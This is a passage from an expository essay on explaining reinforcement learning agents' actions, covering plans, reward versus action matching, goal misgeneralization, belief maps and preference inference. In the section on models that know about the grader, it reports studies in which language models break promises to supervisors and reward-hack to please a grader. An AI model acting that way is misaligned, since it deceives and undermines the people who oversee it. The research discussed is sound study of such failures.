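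A plan is still not a reason in the philosophers' technical sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a goal or intention is not a motivating reason, because it isn't something a person takes to favour her action. If we are told that the agent pushed a box to the right because it was planning to, we will want to know why it was planning to. We can find a better answer in the machinery that builds the plan. The agent took the long way round because a wall blocked the short way, and we can trace how the wall erased the shorter path. A person solving the same puzzle would give the wall as her reason.

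Anyone who thinks an agent must be aware of its reasons will reply that the network only responds to the wall and doesn't take it to count against the short route. No intervention of this kind could prove them wrong, since they could accept every result and still deny that the wall is the network's reason. The explanation would be just as accurate if we called the wall a cause instead, so their objection doesn't affect it.

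A more practical doubt is how many agents are like this one. Sokoban takes place on a grid, and the DRC's memory has the same shape, so the network can store each part of a plan at the position matching the square it concerns, where researchers knew to look. Taufeeque and colleagues found similar results in four other networks of the same design. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a different type of network and in a simplified Pac-Man, but leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. A delivery robot's network may contain no plan. In that case, anyone explaining the robot's choice at the junction could truthfully cite only what the network responded to there and how it learned to respond that way.

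## Whether reward is the agent's reason

Reward is the most obvious candidate for an agent's reason for acting, because textbooks describe reinforcement learning as learning to maximise reward. If the delivery robot turned left to get its 10 points, an explanation that never mentions reward leaves out the robot's reason.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*, make an argument of this kind. Their target is action matching, which means explaining an agent by finding the parts of an image that are enough to make it act as it did. Shi and colleagues' masks work this way, and three members of that team also worked on the newer paper. The argument goes as follows:

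1. An agent's intrinsic goal is to collect as much reward as possible, not to produce particular actions.
2. An explanation of an agent should be in terms of its goal.
3. A method that only keeps the actions the same explains the neural network, not the agent or its task.
4. So an explanation should pick out the features that keep the reward the same.

The claim about networks relies on a comparison with image classifiers. People train a classifier to reproduce correct labels, so matching its outputs captures its purpose. But nobody tells a reinforcement learning agent which actions are correct, and its actions matter only because of the reward they bring.

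But once a driving agent has been trained, only its network determines the steering angle. If a method correctly explains how the network got from the image to the angle, it is hard to see what the explanation leaves out about that decision. So a lot depends on whether reward really is the trained agent's goal.

### Two cases against action matching

Yang and colleagues imagine a car that can avoid an oncoming car by moving left by either 0.12 or 0.15. Both moves earn the same reward, so the researchers count them as the same behaviour. Action matching treats them as different, so a mask may have to include extra parts of the image just to reproduce the exact number. Yang and colleagues call this a kind of overfitting.

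This is a fair complaint if someone wants to know why the car went left rather than straight on. But an accident investigator might want to know why the car moved by only 0.12 when 0.15 would have given it more room, and the extra parts of the image could be the answer. Miller's point about contrastive questions applies here, because the right amount of detail depends on the question. An investigator who doesn't care about small differences can ignore them without bringing in reward, by requiring the mask to preserve "left" rather than the exact number.

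In the other case, two agents see the same balls and both move right. One has to catch balls and is going after the middle one. The other has to avoid balls and is getting away from the one on the left. Yang and colleagues say that action matching would explain both moves in the same way because the action is the same.

That doesn't follow, because action matching runs the masked image through the agent's own network. If the catcher's network responds to the middle ball and the avoider's responds to the left ball, hiding the middle ball changes what the catcher does but not what the avoider does, so the two masks would differ. They would be identical if the two agents had identical networks, but then the same process would have produced both moves, and only the rules of the games would differ.

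Reward matching has the opposite problem. If engineers freeze one of these agents and then change the scoring, the agent stays the same inside and keeps making the same moves, but the explanation may change because each move now earns a different reward.

### Training a mask to preserve the reward

Yang and colleagues call their method RL-in-RL, because it uses reinforcement learning to interpret a reinforcement learning agent. Like Shi and colleagues, they freeze the agent and train a second network to produce masks, but they train it differently:

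1. The mask network produces a mask for an image $s_t$, which gives a masked image $\tilde{s}_t$.
2. The frozen agent chooses an action $a_t$ for the original image and an action $\tilde{a}_t$ for the masked one.
3. The environment gives a reward for each action, both taken in the original state.
4. The mask network receives its own reward, which is higher the closer those two rewards are.

The mask network's reward is

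$$\tilde{r}_t = -D\big(R(s_t, a_t),\, R(s_t, \tilde{a}_t)\big)$$

where $R$ is the environment's reward function and $D$ measures the distance between two rewards. The best possible score is zero, which the mask network gets when both actions earn the same.

At this stage, Shi and colleagues could calculate how a small change to the mask would change the action and adjust the mask accordingly, so they did not need reinforcement learning. The environment's reward function is a black box that doesn't allow this calculation, so the mask network has to learn by trial and error. Each of its episodes lasts only one step, because two different actions would leave the agent in two different states and comparing later rewards would be misleading.

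As in Shi and colleagues' method, a penalty weighted by $\alpha$ discourages masks that leave too much of the image visible. The full objective is

$$J = \mathbb{E}[\tilde{r}_t] - \alpha \lVert m_t \rVert_1$$

where $m_t$ is the mask.

They also describe a version that compares the discounted rewards over $K$ steps. The mask affects only the first action. After that, the agent sees everything again and follows its usual policy from wherever that action led. Beechey and colleagues compute their local performance scores in almost the same way, hiding features in one state and leaving the agent fully informed afterwards. When $K$ covers the whole episode, reward matching is a way of explaining performance.

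The delivery robot shows why $K$ matters. It earns points only for deliveries, so either turn at the junction earns zero. With $K = 1$, a completely black mask would match the reward perfectly. With $K = 3$, the left turn earns 8.1 and the right turn still earns nothing, so the mask has to keep whatever makes the robot turn left. If the two corridors are equally long, however, the best mask leaves out the arrow on the wall for every value of $K$, because the arrow determines the turn but doesn't affect the reward.

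Rewards are nearly as rare in some Atari games as in the robot's building. In Pong, only 1.36% of steps had a nonzero reward. The one-step masks for Pong still look sensible, which Yang and colleagues take as evidence that the method can handle such rare rewards. Perhaps the mask network applies what it learned from the few rewarded steps to the others. But at most steps almost any action would have earned zero, so the mask had nothing to match.

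### The yellow line

Yang and colleagues let agents play three Atari games while seeing only what a mask left visible, and averaged the returns over five random seeds.

| Kind of mask | Enduro | Seaquest | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward matching | 2,802 | 2,561 | 738 |
| Action matching | 2,755 | 2,357 | 740 |
| Perturbation | 1,741 | 1,830 | 563 |
| Gradient | 820 | 836 | 298 |

The masks from reward matching and action matching performed similarly, and both did far better than the older kinds of saliency map. Reward matching was ahead by 1.7% on Enduro and 8.7% on Seaquest, and behind by 0.3% on Space Invaders. Yang and colleagues call the two comparable and say they aren't trying to beat every action matching method. Even a larger gap wouldn't have settled whether reward is the agent's reason, because these figures measure how well a masked agent plays, not why the original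 agent acted.

In Breakout, one mask was bright at the top of the bricks, and they suggest that the agent prefers to send the ball there to get a higher reward. This claim goes beyond their evidence. Atrey and colleagues' experiments with tunnels showed how unreliable such interpretations can be.

The two methods differed more clearly in the Duckietown driving simulator. The agent controls its speed and steering. It earns reward for driving fast and keeping to the right side of the lane, and loses reward for hitting obstacles or leaving the road. Action matching highlighted the white line on the left, the yellow line in the middle and the white line on the right. Reward matching highlighted only the right-hand line, or the left-hand one when no other line was in view.

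Yang and colleagues tested which lines mattered by deleting them one at a time and letting the original agent drive, averaging the results over 100 random seeds. The agent's return stayed about the same without the yellow line, fell slightly without the left line, and fell sharply without the right line. They conclude that the yellow line is redundant and that action matching wrongly highlighted it.

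The experiment shows that the agent can get a good return without the yellow line. It leaves open whether the line affects the steering, and another experiment by Yang and colleagues suggests that it does. They compared the actions of the masked and unmasked agents on three versions of the road. The actions differed more when the yellow line was missing, and less when the road had two extra yellow lines. Yang and colleagues think the line helps the agent to locate itself precisely and so to take exactly the same action. If they are right, the line is part of what produces the steering angle, so an explanation of the angle should mention it, although an explanation of the return needn't.

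They did rule out one other possible cause of the difference. Reward matching and action matching normally use different training methods, so the highlighting of the yellow line might have been a side effect of the training method. To check this, they used reinforcement learning to train a mask network that matched actions, and it still highlighted the yellow line.

#### An agent that never saw the line

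Yang and colleagues trained a new agent on a road without a yellow line and then applied action matching to it. The masks still highlighted the yellow line. The researchers say the masks must be wrong, because this agent's decisions obviously have nothing to do with a feature it never saw in training.

But a network can respond to something it has never seen, because its weights turn any image into an action. This agent had learned to steer by white lines, and whatever detects them inside the network may well respond to a yellow line too, since it has much the same shape and also stands out against the tarmac. Yang and colleagues rely on this kind of response themselves when they say that an agent went wrong at a zigzag turn, which it had never met in training, because it attended to the grass.

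So the missing line shows that yellow lines played no part in forming this policy, but they may still affect what it does now. An experimenter could test this by showing the agent the same stretch of road with and without the line. The mask would be wrong if the steering stayed the same and right if it changed, even though such a response would be an accident of training and useless for driving.

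Yang and colleagues concede at the end that the features found by action matching help people predict what the agent will do. They compare the features found by reward matching to a "safety boundary", the things that must be visible for the agent to perform as expected, and hope that the two will complement each other. This is sensible but hard to reconcile with their claim that action matching can't truly interpret the agent. An explanation of an action is worse if it leaves out a feature that helps to determine that action.

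### Does a trained agent aim for reward?

Yang and colleagues assume that reward is the agent's goal. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, has argued that reward is not the optimisation target of a trained agent. *Two notions of a goal*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, examines this claim.

The case for Turner's claim starts from what reward does during training. In many methods, including the PPO algorithm used to train Yang and colleagues' agents, a reward makes the agent more likely to repeat the actions that led to it. If a robot recognises a door, goes through it and delivers a parcel, the reward for the delivery strengthens its tendency to recognise such doors and go through them. This doesn't require the robot to represent the reward, let alone aim for it.

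Suppose someone installs a button in the corridor that gives the robot 10 points without a delivery. A robot that aimed for reward and understood the button would press it. But if the robot never pressed the button in training, reward has never reinforced that action, and the robot may drive past with its parcel.

Training that selects agents for getting a lot of reward need not produce agents that want reward, because it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the robot earns points only for deliveries, selection for points is also selection for deliveries, and if every parcel goes to a red door, it is also selection for reaching red doors. Some theorems guarantee that certain algorithms will find the policy with the most reward if the agent keeps trying every action in every situation, but a real robot can't do that.

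Critics have replied that this works only as long as the reward always matches success at the task. Suppose the scoring system sometimes awards points for a parcel left outside the wrong room. A robot that understands the scoring will then earn more points by aiming for them than by aiming to deliver parcels, and training will gradually favour aiming for points. This objection is serious for an agent that can understand how its scoring works, but much weaker for a small network that steers a simulated car.

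Other critics think the dispute is partly about words, because "the agent maximises reward" could refer to either the training algorithm or the policy it produces. The algorithm's target is reward, but the policy may have another target or none. The first step of Yang and colleagues' argument is true of the algorithm, but their conclusion about explanations requires it to be true of the policy as well.

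### Agents that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a policy can pursue something other than what its training rewarded. They trained agents on simple video games in which something else always accompanied the reward, then separated the two.

| Game | What earned reward in training | Change for the test | What the agent did |
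|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Reaching a coin, always at the right-hand end | Coin in a random place | Ran to the end, usually ignoring the coin |
| Maze | Reaching cheese, always in the top right corner | Cheese in a random place | Went to the top right corner |
| Maze with coloured shapes | Reaching a yellow line | A yellow gem and a red line | Usually went to the gem (89% of 102 trials) |
| Keys and chests | Opening chests, which outnumbered keys two to one | Keys outnumbered chests two to one | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

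The agents were still competent. The CoinRun agent dodged enemies and obstacles on its way past the coin. In the keys game, the agent occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory at the top of the screen.

A defender of Yang and colleagues could say that the CoinRun agent was still pursuing reward and was merely wrong about where to find it, like a man who drinks petrol because he thinks it is gin. Langosco and colleagues have evidence against this. They trained actor-critic agents and found that the critic's estimates of future reward were highest at the end of the level. In tests on 950 images, the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to those estimates, so the critic was indeed wrong about the reward.

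But the agent wasn't following the critic either. Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level permeable. The critic's value was highest just in front of the wall, so an agent going where it expected the most reward should have stopped there. The agent went straight through the wall all 114 times it reached it. "It was moving right" describes its behaviour better than "it was going where it expected reward", even if we allow for mistaken expectations. The actor might contain a separate estimate of reward, but the experiments show no sign of one.

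Reward matching wouldn't help anyone understand this agent in the test levels. When the agent runs past the coin, it earns nothing, so any mask that also makes it miss the coin preserves the reward. In most positions, a completely black mask would preserve the reward.

#### How much the training levels matter

This kind of failure is common but not inevitable. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin Shah and others, repeated the CoinRun experiment and got the same result. It also found that scattering coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough to make the agent collect coins anywhere in the level.

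How often an agent gets the coin can be a misleading sign of whether it is trying to, though. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with the standard training got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the trained agent's small advantage may come only from being better at avoiding monsters and lava and at not getting stuck.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* why training for expected return allows such failures. They prove that if levels where two goals conflict are rare enough, a policy that pursues the wrong one everywhere can still be very close to optimal.

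For example, suppose the blue tape marks the shorter corridor on 99 of every 100 training trips and the longer one on the remaining trip. A robot that follows the tape loses about 1.5 points on that trip, earning 6.6 instead of 8.1, but its average loss over all the trips is only 0.015. Training that stops within 0.02 of the best possible return could therefore produce either a robot that follows the tape or one that takes the shorter corridor.

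Their remedy is to look for the levels where the agent does worst compared with what was possible. For a policy $\pi$ in a level $\theta$, this shortfall is the expected regret:

$$\text{Regret}(\pi; \theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi'; \theta) - V(\pi; \theta)$$

where $V$ is the expected return. An opponent that picked the levels with the most regret would put the tape in the longer corridor on every trip, and the robot that follows tape would lose 1.5 points each time. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy which comes close to minimising this worst-case regret must also do well on the intended goal after any shift within the same range of levels. In their experiments, existing methods based on regret were more reliable than standard training but sometimes still failed.

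#### Inside the maze agent

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer, Turner and colleagues (2023) studied what produced the actions of one of these agents. During its training, the cheese had always been in the 5 × 5 block of squares at the top right of the maze. The team collected about 5,000 mazes in which the agent had to choose at some point between the cheese and the top-right corner.

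The agent went to the cheese in roughly 71% of the mazes and often to the corner in the rest, so neither goal explains everything it did. Mini and colleagues correctly predicted its choice 82.4% of the time from three measurements of how far away the cheese was. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after they controlled for the number of steps, which suggests that being visually close to the cheese prompted the agent to go for it.

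They found 11 channels, out of 128 in a layer about halfway through the network, that tracked the cheese's position. They replaced the activity in these channels with activity from another maze. This changed the agent's most likely action at the point of choice in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

They then changed just one of the 32,768 numbers at that stage of the network, to make one of the channels register cheese in a part of the maze where there was none. The agent often went there and ignored the real cheese, though going there earned no reward. A faithful explanation of that move would cite the state that registered the cheese's position, and adding that the agent wanted reward wouldn't make it more accurate. But the explanation would be incomplete. Moving the real cheese redirected the agent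 more reliably than editing all 11 channels did, so other parts of the network must also respond to the cheese.

### Models that know about the grader

Language models are a harder case for Turner's argument because they have usually been trained on text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins. The later training can then strengthen an existing tendency to think about reward.

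Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether reward is a model's reason for acting, in work at Apollo Research and OpenAI. A model that pursues the grader's approval and one that pursues the intended task behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The researchers therefore trained a model further on documents they had written to change its beliefs about the grader, then checked whether its choices changed.

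In one test, a model had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a task. A version of OpenAI's o3 from late in its capabilities-focused training broke the promise 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewarded completing the task, and 9% of the time after reading that the grader rewarded honesty. For gpt-oss-120b, the average shift in behaviour towards whatever the grader supposedly preferred rose from 33% to 86% after the model was trained to reward-hack, meaning to get high scores in ways its designers didn't intend.

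For these models, an explanation that mentions reward can be a true account of a particular choice, because changing their beliefs about the grader changed what they did. At least one of the two sets of documents must have been false, so the choices depended on what the model believed about reward, not on the reward itself. Being a reinforcement learning agent isn't enough to make such an explanation true, since the CoinRun agent was one too.

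The result doesn't show that these models value reward for its own sake. A model might follow a grader's preferences because it takes them as the best available evidence of what people want from it. Even then, the grader's preferences would be part of its reason for breaking the promise.

### Why the agent has its policy and why it acted

Even when an agent doesn't aim for reward, reward helps explain how it came to have its policy. The delivery robot follows blue tape because turning towards tape in the training building led to deliveries, which earned points. It makes a particular left turn because there is tape on the left. In Dretske's terms, the history of reward is a structuring cause of the turn and the tape is its triggering cause.

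An engineer could separate the reward's role in training from its role in the robot's current behavior by changing the reward at different times. If she had rewarded something else during training, the robot might have learned to ignore the tape, but if she changes the reward after freezing the weights, it still turns left. Similarly, in the games with falling balls, the different rewards explain how one network came to respond to the middle ball and the other to the left ball, but each agent's move depends on its current network and the balls it sees.

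*Two notions of a goal* also distinguishes learning from acting. An agent whose training has ended only acts, but people keep learning as they act. People sometimes make a similar point about evolution and the tendencies we are born with. According to the essay, that comparison doesn't help with its own distinction, which has to hold within a single lifetime because people are born with very few goals and learn the rest from feedback. If a robot keeps learning at work, today's reward may affect how it turns tomorrow, but it can't explain the turn it was given for, because it came after that turn.

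Some methods nevertheless work out an action's purpose from what happened afterwards. Guo, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Advantage Actor-Critic with Reasoner*, add a third network, the Reasoner, to an actor and a critic. It learns to give each action one of four purposes, depending on how much the agent gained and how much the screen changed. The gain is

$$G_t = w_1\big(v(s_{t+1}) - v(s_t)\big) + (1 - w_1)\, r_t$$

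where $v$ is the critic's estimate of a state's value and $w_1$ sets the balance between the rise in that estimate and the immediate reward. The method counts a gain or a change as large if it is at least the average for a sample of recent actions.

| | Large change on screen | Small change on screen |
|---|---|---|
| Large gain | Breakout | Self-improvement |
| Small gain | Prospect | Hovering |

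Guo and colleagues assume that every action is rational and that agents are "lazy", meaning they stay where they are unless something such as a reward moves them. So their method gives every action a purpose, whether or not the agent had one. It also relies on the critic, which the CoinRun agent ignored when it ran through the wall, and on the next image, which the agent hadn't seen when it acted.

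The labels can still be useful descriptions of behaviour. In a failed game of Super Mario Bros, the labels changed rapidly just before the failure, and Guo and colleagues suggest using such changes as a warning. In another experiment, they made the agent's choices increasingly random. The share of actions labelled "breakout" fell and the share labelled "hovering" rose, but the Reasoner still assigned a purpose to every move, including those made at random.

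## Explaining an action that was not the best one

Guo and colleagues' Reasoner finds a purpose for every move, however bad. An argument that sounds just as natural leads to the opposite conclusion, that reasons cannot explain a bad move. A reason for an action is something that favours it. If turning right is better than turning left, then everything that matters, taken together, favours right. Nothing then favours left over right, so someone who asks why the robot turned left can learn the cause but not a reason.

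The argument applies only to reasons "taken together". A slower corridor may be quieter, which is a reason to use it, though not a good enough one. A bigger problem is that the argument concerns what really favours an action, while an agent acts on what it believes favours the action. That belief can be wrong, as Othello's was.

### Explanations that prove an action was best

Some older methods treated an explanation as a proof that the action was optimal. In *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes*, Khan, Poupart and Black (2009) explained the advice of two planning systems. One recommended courses to undergraduates, and the other helped people with dementia to wash their hands. Both systems used a complete model of probabilities and rewards to compute the action with the highest expected utility. Khan and colleagues therefore took explaining a decision to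 mean explaining why no other action had a higher expected utility.

Their explanations consist of template sentences. A typical one tells the student that these courses are likely to lead to a certain situation about so many times, more than any other choice would. An explanation is "sufficient" if its sentences are enough to prove the action optimal. To find the shortest one, the method ranks the possible situations by how much they contribute and adds them one at a time until

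$$\sum_{i \le k} \lambda_i r_i + \sum_{i > k} \lambda_i \underline{r}_i \;>\; Q^*(s,a) \quad \text{for every other action } a$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the expected number of times the system reaches situation $i$, $r_i$ is the reward there, and $k$ is the number of situations in the explanation. The second sum covers the situations left out of the explanation and uses the lowest reward each could have had, $\underline{r}_i$.

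Suppose the recommended courses give a student a 0.9 chance of completing one requirement and a 0.8 chance of completing another. Each requirement is worth 10 points if completed and nothing otherwise, so the recommendation is worth 17 points. If the best alternative is worth 8, the explanation only needs to mention the first requirement, which contributes 9 points by itself. If it is worth 12, the explanation needs both requirements. Khan and colleagues found the same pattern in 182 course-advising cases. One sentence was enough in 134 of them, where the alternative they compared was worth 46% as much as the recommended action on average. In the other 48, which needed two sentences, the average was 81%.

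Khan and colleagues define a sufficient explanation as a proof that an action is optimal, so, as they point out, no sufficient explanation exists for a non-optimal action. By Miller's definition, such a proof is a justification. It also explains the action here because these systems choose actions by computing the quantity that the proof is about.

When the model is wrong, a proof can correctly explain a recommendation without justifying it. The course adviser, for example, learned its probabilities from several years of student records. If the university then made one of the courses much harder, the system might recommend it to a student who was likely to fail, along with a valid proof that the course was the best choice according to the model.

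### A robot that expects to fall into a pit

Suppose a robot at a junction can collect a safe 1 point on the left. On the right are a goal worth 10 points and a pit that costs 10. The robot expects to reach the goal with probability 0.4 and to fall into the pit with probability 0.6, so it values turning right at

$$0.4 \times 10 + 0.6 \times (-10) = -2$$

and goes left. In fact it would reach the goal nine times out of ten, perhaps because someone put a railing along the pit after training ended. Turning right is really worth $0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times (-10) = 8$, so turning left costs the robot 7 points on average.

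"It turned left because it expected to fall into the pit" can be a faithful explanation even though nothing in the building makes turning left better than turning right. The expectation is false, but the robot had it and acted on it. An engineer can test the explanation by raising the robot's estimate of its chance of reaching the goal above 0.55. Its value for turning right would then rise above 1, and it would turn right.

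An ordinary value-based agent stores only the totals, −2 and 1, not these probabilities, so an explanation based on those totals leaves out the pit. In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) keep the missing information by having the agent learn a second table, called a belief map, alongside the action values. For each state and action, the map $\mathbf{H}(s,a)$ records how often the agent expects to visit each later state and take each action there, with later visits discounted.

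The belief map follows the same update rule as Q-learning, with a visit in place of the reward:

$$\mathbf{H}(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow \mathbf{H}(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\big(\mathbf{1}_{s_t,a_t} + \gamma\,\mathbf{H}(s_{t+1},a^*) - \mathbf{H}(s_t,a_t)\big)$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how much each update changes the map. $\mathbf{1}_{s_t,a_t}$ is a table with a 1 for the current state and action and 0 elsewhere, and $a^*$ is the action with the highest estimated value in the next state.

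Now let $\mathbf{R}$ be a table of the reward for every state and action. If we multiply each entry of the map by the matching reward and add up the results, we get the action value:

$$\mathbf{H}(s,a) \cdot \mathbf{R} = Q(s,a)$$

Yau and colleagues prove this by induction. At the start of training both tables contain only zeros, so the equation holds. If it holds before an update, then multiplying the updated map by the rewards gives

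$$(1-\alpha)\,Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\big(r_t + \gamma\,Q(s_{t+1},a^*)\big)$$

which is exactly the number that Q-learning writes into its own table. The equation therefore holds after every update, as long as the reward depends only on the state and the action.

For the robot at the junction, the map for turning right would look like this, ignoring discounting:

| Later event | Visits the robot expects | True expected visits | Reward | Share of the robot's estimate | Share of the true value |
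|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 0.4 | 0.9 | 10 | 4 | 9 |
| Pit | 0.6 | 0.1 | −10 | −6 | −1 |
| Total | | | | −2 | 8 |

The robot chooses its turn by comparing −2 with 1. It doesn't consult this map, and would turn the same way if an engineer deleted the map. The map records the experience that went into the −2, so in Dretske's terms it describes a structuring cause of the turn. "It expected to fall into the pit" is therefore shorthand for saying that the robot turned left because its estimate for right was lower, and that this estimate was low because turning right had so often led to the pit in training.

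#### A blackjack player that sticks too early

Yau and colleagues tried the method on a simplified version of blackjack, in which a player asks for cards ("hits") or stops ("sticks") and loses by going over 21. They compared a well-trained agent with one trained on a small, fixed set of recorded games. In their example, the dealer shows a 5 and the player's cards add up to 7. The poorly trained agent's map gives more weight to going over 21 after a hit than the good agent's map, and Yau and colleagues conclude that this is why it sticks early. They show the difference only as shades of colour, without numbers.

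No single card can take a player from 7 to over 21, so the agent must expect to bust on a later draw. An attribution method that scores the cards on the table couldn't have revealed this.

Another way to find out what an agent is heading for is to run it from the same state many times and count where it ends up. At the junction, this would only show the robot going left. If the experimenter forced it to go right, it would reach the goal nine times out of ten. The simulation would be accurate, but it would not reveal the false expectation that explains the turn.

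The maps also suit contrastive questions, because an investigator can subtract one action's map from another's. In the Taxi game, Yau and colleagues compared the best action with the second best. In one state, the two maps showed different but equally good routes. In another, the second-best action would have left the taxi stuck in place.

They call the contents of a map intended outcomes, but "expected" is a better word, because the map for turning right includes the pit and the robot doesn't intend to fall into it.

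### Can anyone recover the expectations afterwards?

Yau and colleagues also claim to prove that no method could produce such explanations for an agent after ordinary training. In their example, an agent first chooses between two states. In each, one action earns 2 points and the other earns 1, so both first moves are worth 2. Someone who knows only that the starting state is worth 2 can't tell which way the agent expects to go.

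The example proves that a value estimate can fit more than one expected future. But the theorem is that the explanation is impossible in every problem with several optimal policies, and one example can show only that no method works for all such problems. Even in the example, someone with the agent's full table of values and a map of the environment could work out what the agent would do after either first move, because one action is clearly better in each later state.

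The problem can arise even when there is only one optimal policy. If the robot's right turn can lead only to the goal or the pit, anyone who knows the rewards can work out that a value of −2 means a 0.4 chance of the goal and a 0.6 chance of the pit. If the turn can also lead to a dead end worth nothing, the same −2 could come from a 0.2 chance of the pit and a 0.8 chance of the dead end. The value then no longer determines which outcomes the robot expects, although turning right is still the only optimal choice.

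An investigator can examine more than value estimates. Bush and colleagues read a Sokoban agent's future route from its memory after training had ended, without needing a special record kept during training. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it doesn't cover what the rest of a network may contain. Yau and colleagues explain that they aren't trying to understand the agent's internal computations.

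Yau and colleagues' own guarantee is weaker for deep networks. They train a second network to estimate the map, but both networks start with random weights, so the map and the values don't match at first. Training should bring them closer but isn't guaranteed to make them match exactly. Yau and colleagues warn that a mismatch could lead people to attribute the wrong intention to an agent and, in extreme cases, blame the wrong party for an accident.

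An engineer could multiply the estimated map by the rewards and check that the result matches the value estimate, but a wrong map can also pass this check. If the robot had learned 0.4 for the goal and 0.6 for the pit, a false map with 0.2 for the pit and 0.8 for the dead end would give the same value. The ambiguity that Yau and colleagues found in value estimates therefore also limits how well anyone can check their maps.

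### Where poor actions come from

A mistaken estimate is only one source of poor actions, and a faithful explanation looks different for each.

| Source | Example | What a faithful explanation contains |
|---|---|---|
| Random exploration | The robot values right more highly but a random draw sends it left | The draw, how likely it was, and the estimates it overrode |
| Wrong estimate | The robot overestimates the danger of the pit | The estimates it compared and, if possible, the expectations behind them |
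| Missing information | The robot can't see whether a fire door is open | What it observed, what it estimated from that, and what it couldn't observe |
| Different goal | The CoinRun agent runs past the coin | The outcome or feature it was following instead |

During training, Yau and colleagues' agents explored by taking random actions with a probability that, for blackjack, fell from 1 to 0.05. At that final rate, a robot with two choices at a junction would take the one it valued less on 2.5% of its visits. Nothing at the junction explains why it did so on one visit and not another. A saliency map of the camera image would still highlight something when the action was random, so an investigator first needs to know whether the agent was exploring. The designers included random actions because trying other actions can improve the agent's estimates, but this is their reason for building the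 agent that way rather than the agent's reason for acting.

The robot's estimates can be accurate even when it lacks information. The delivery robot that can't see the fire door, for instance, correctly values left at 6.2 and right at 6.6, so it goes right. On a day when the door is open, this earns it 6.6 instead of 8.1. Turning right was a poor choice given the true state of the building, but it was the best one for a robot that couldn't see the door. Engineers who mistook this for a wrong estimate might train the robot for longer, which wouldn't help because the robot first needs a way to see the door, and then practice at using it.

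An action that looks poor may serve the agent's own goal very well. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) discusses agents that Ibarz and others trained in 2018 on a learned estimate of the reward instead of a game's own score. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key. The agent also received learned reward for states that merely come before success, so it stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. This was terrible play by the game's score but a good way to collect the learned reward. An explanation of a poor action should therefore specify the reward by which it was poor.

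Explaining an action that was not the best one can be hard in practice. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied agents that play Kangaroo, a game in which a mother kangaroo must climb to the top floor to rescue her joey. The agents tended to stay on the bottom floor and punch monkeys. Delfosse and colleagues blame the scoring, which they say rewards punching more than the rescue. But when they gave agents an extra reward for moving towards the joey, the agents completed the level and averaged 4,050 points, against 2,777 without the extra reward. So the agents that stayed on the bottom floor could have scored more by climbing.

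In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) removed the dangerous monkeys and coconuts from the game, so that the kangaroo could walk safely to her joey. Six kinds of agent that had scored between about 6,200 and 14,300 in the normal game then scored 81 or less. The agents may have been pursuing monkeys all along, or pursuing points without ever having learned another way to get them.

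### Telling an error from a different goal

Watching the agents for longer may never settle this. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general result about working out what people want from what they do. They represent a person as a reward function $R$, which is what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns wants into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. Together these produce the policy:

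$$p(R) = \pi$$

An observer sees only the policy $\pi$. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, because a planner could ignore the reward and produce the same policy every time. An observer who assumes nothing about the planner therefore can't rule out any reward function, even if they know exactly what the person would do in every situation.

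People usually respond to this kind of problem by choosing the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. They found that some absurd accounts are among the simplest:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner simply produces this behaviour.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do at each moment, and always succeeds.
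- The person wants to avoid doing exactly what they do, and always fails.

Each of these needs little more than a description of the behaviour. A sensible account would also have to specify the person's biases, which takes more information. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last point informally, without proving it. The whole result also assumes a "reasonable" programming language, since a contrived one could make any account short.

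The most troubling case is a complete reversal. If $-p$ is the planner that treats every reward as its opposite, then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

A robot that avoids the pit can be described as having the goal of avoiding it and being good at that, or as having the goal of reaching it and being very bad at that. Both descriptions fit the robot's behaviour exactly, and they are about equally simple.

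People judge each other's goals and mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share "normative assumptions", or beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. Nobody could have learned these from behaviour alone. Ward and colleagues' behavioural test for intention also needs such an assumption, because it is reliable only for an agent that adapts well when circumstances change.

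The result is less of an obstacle for artificial agents, because engineers can examine more than behaviour. They know that Q-learning raises an estimate after a reward and that the robot takes the action with the higher estimate, which rules out the explanation that the robot seeks the pit. They can print its two estimates, and if they kept a belief map, they can see how much the pit contributed. For a deep Q-network playing Kangaroo, they could check whether its estimated values rise as the kangaroo approaches her joey. If the values don't rise, the network hasn't learned that climbing leads to reward.

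### Good play for a poor reason

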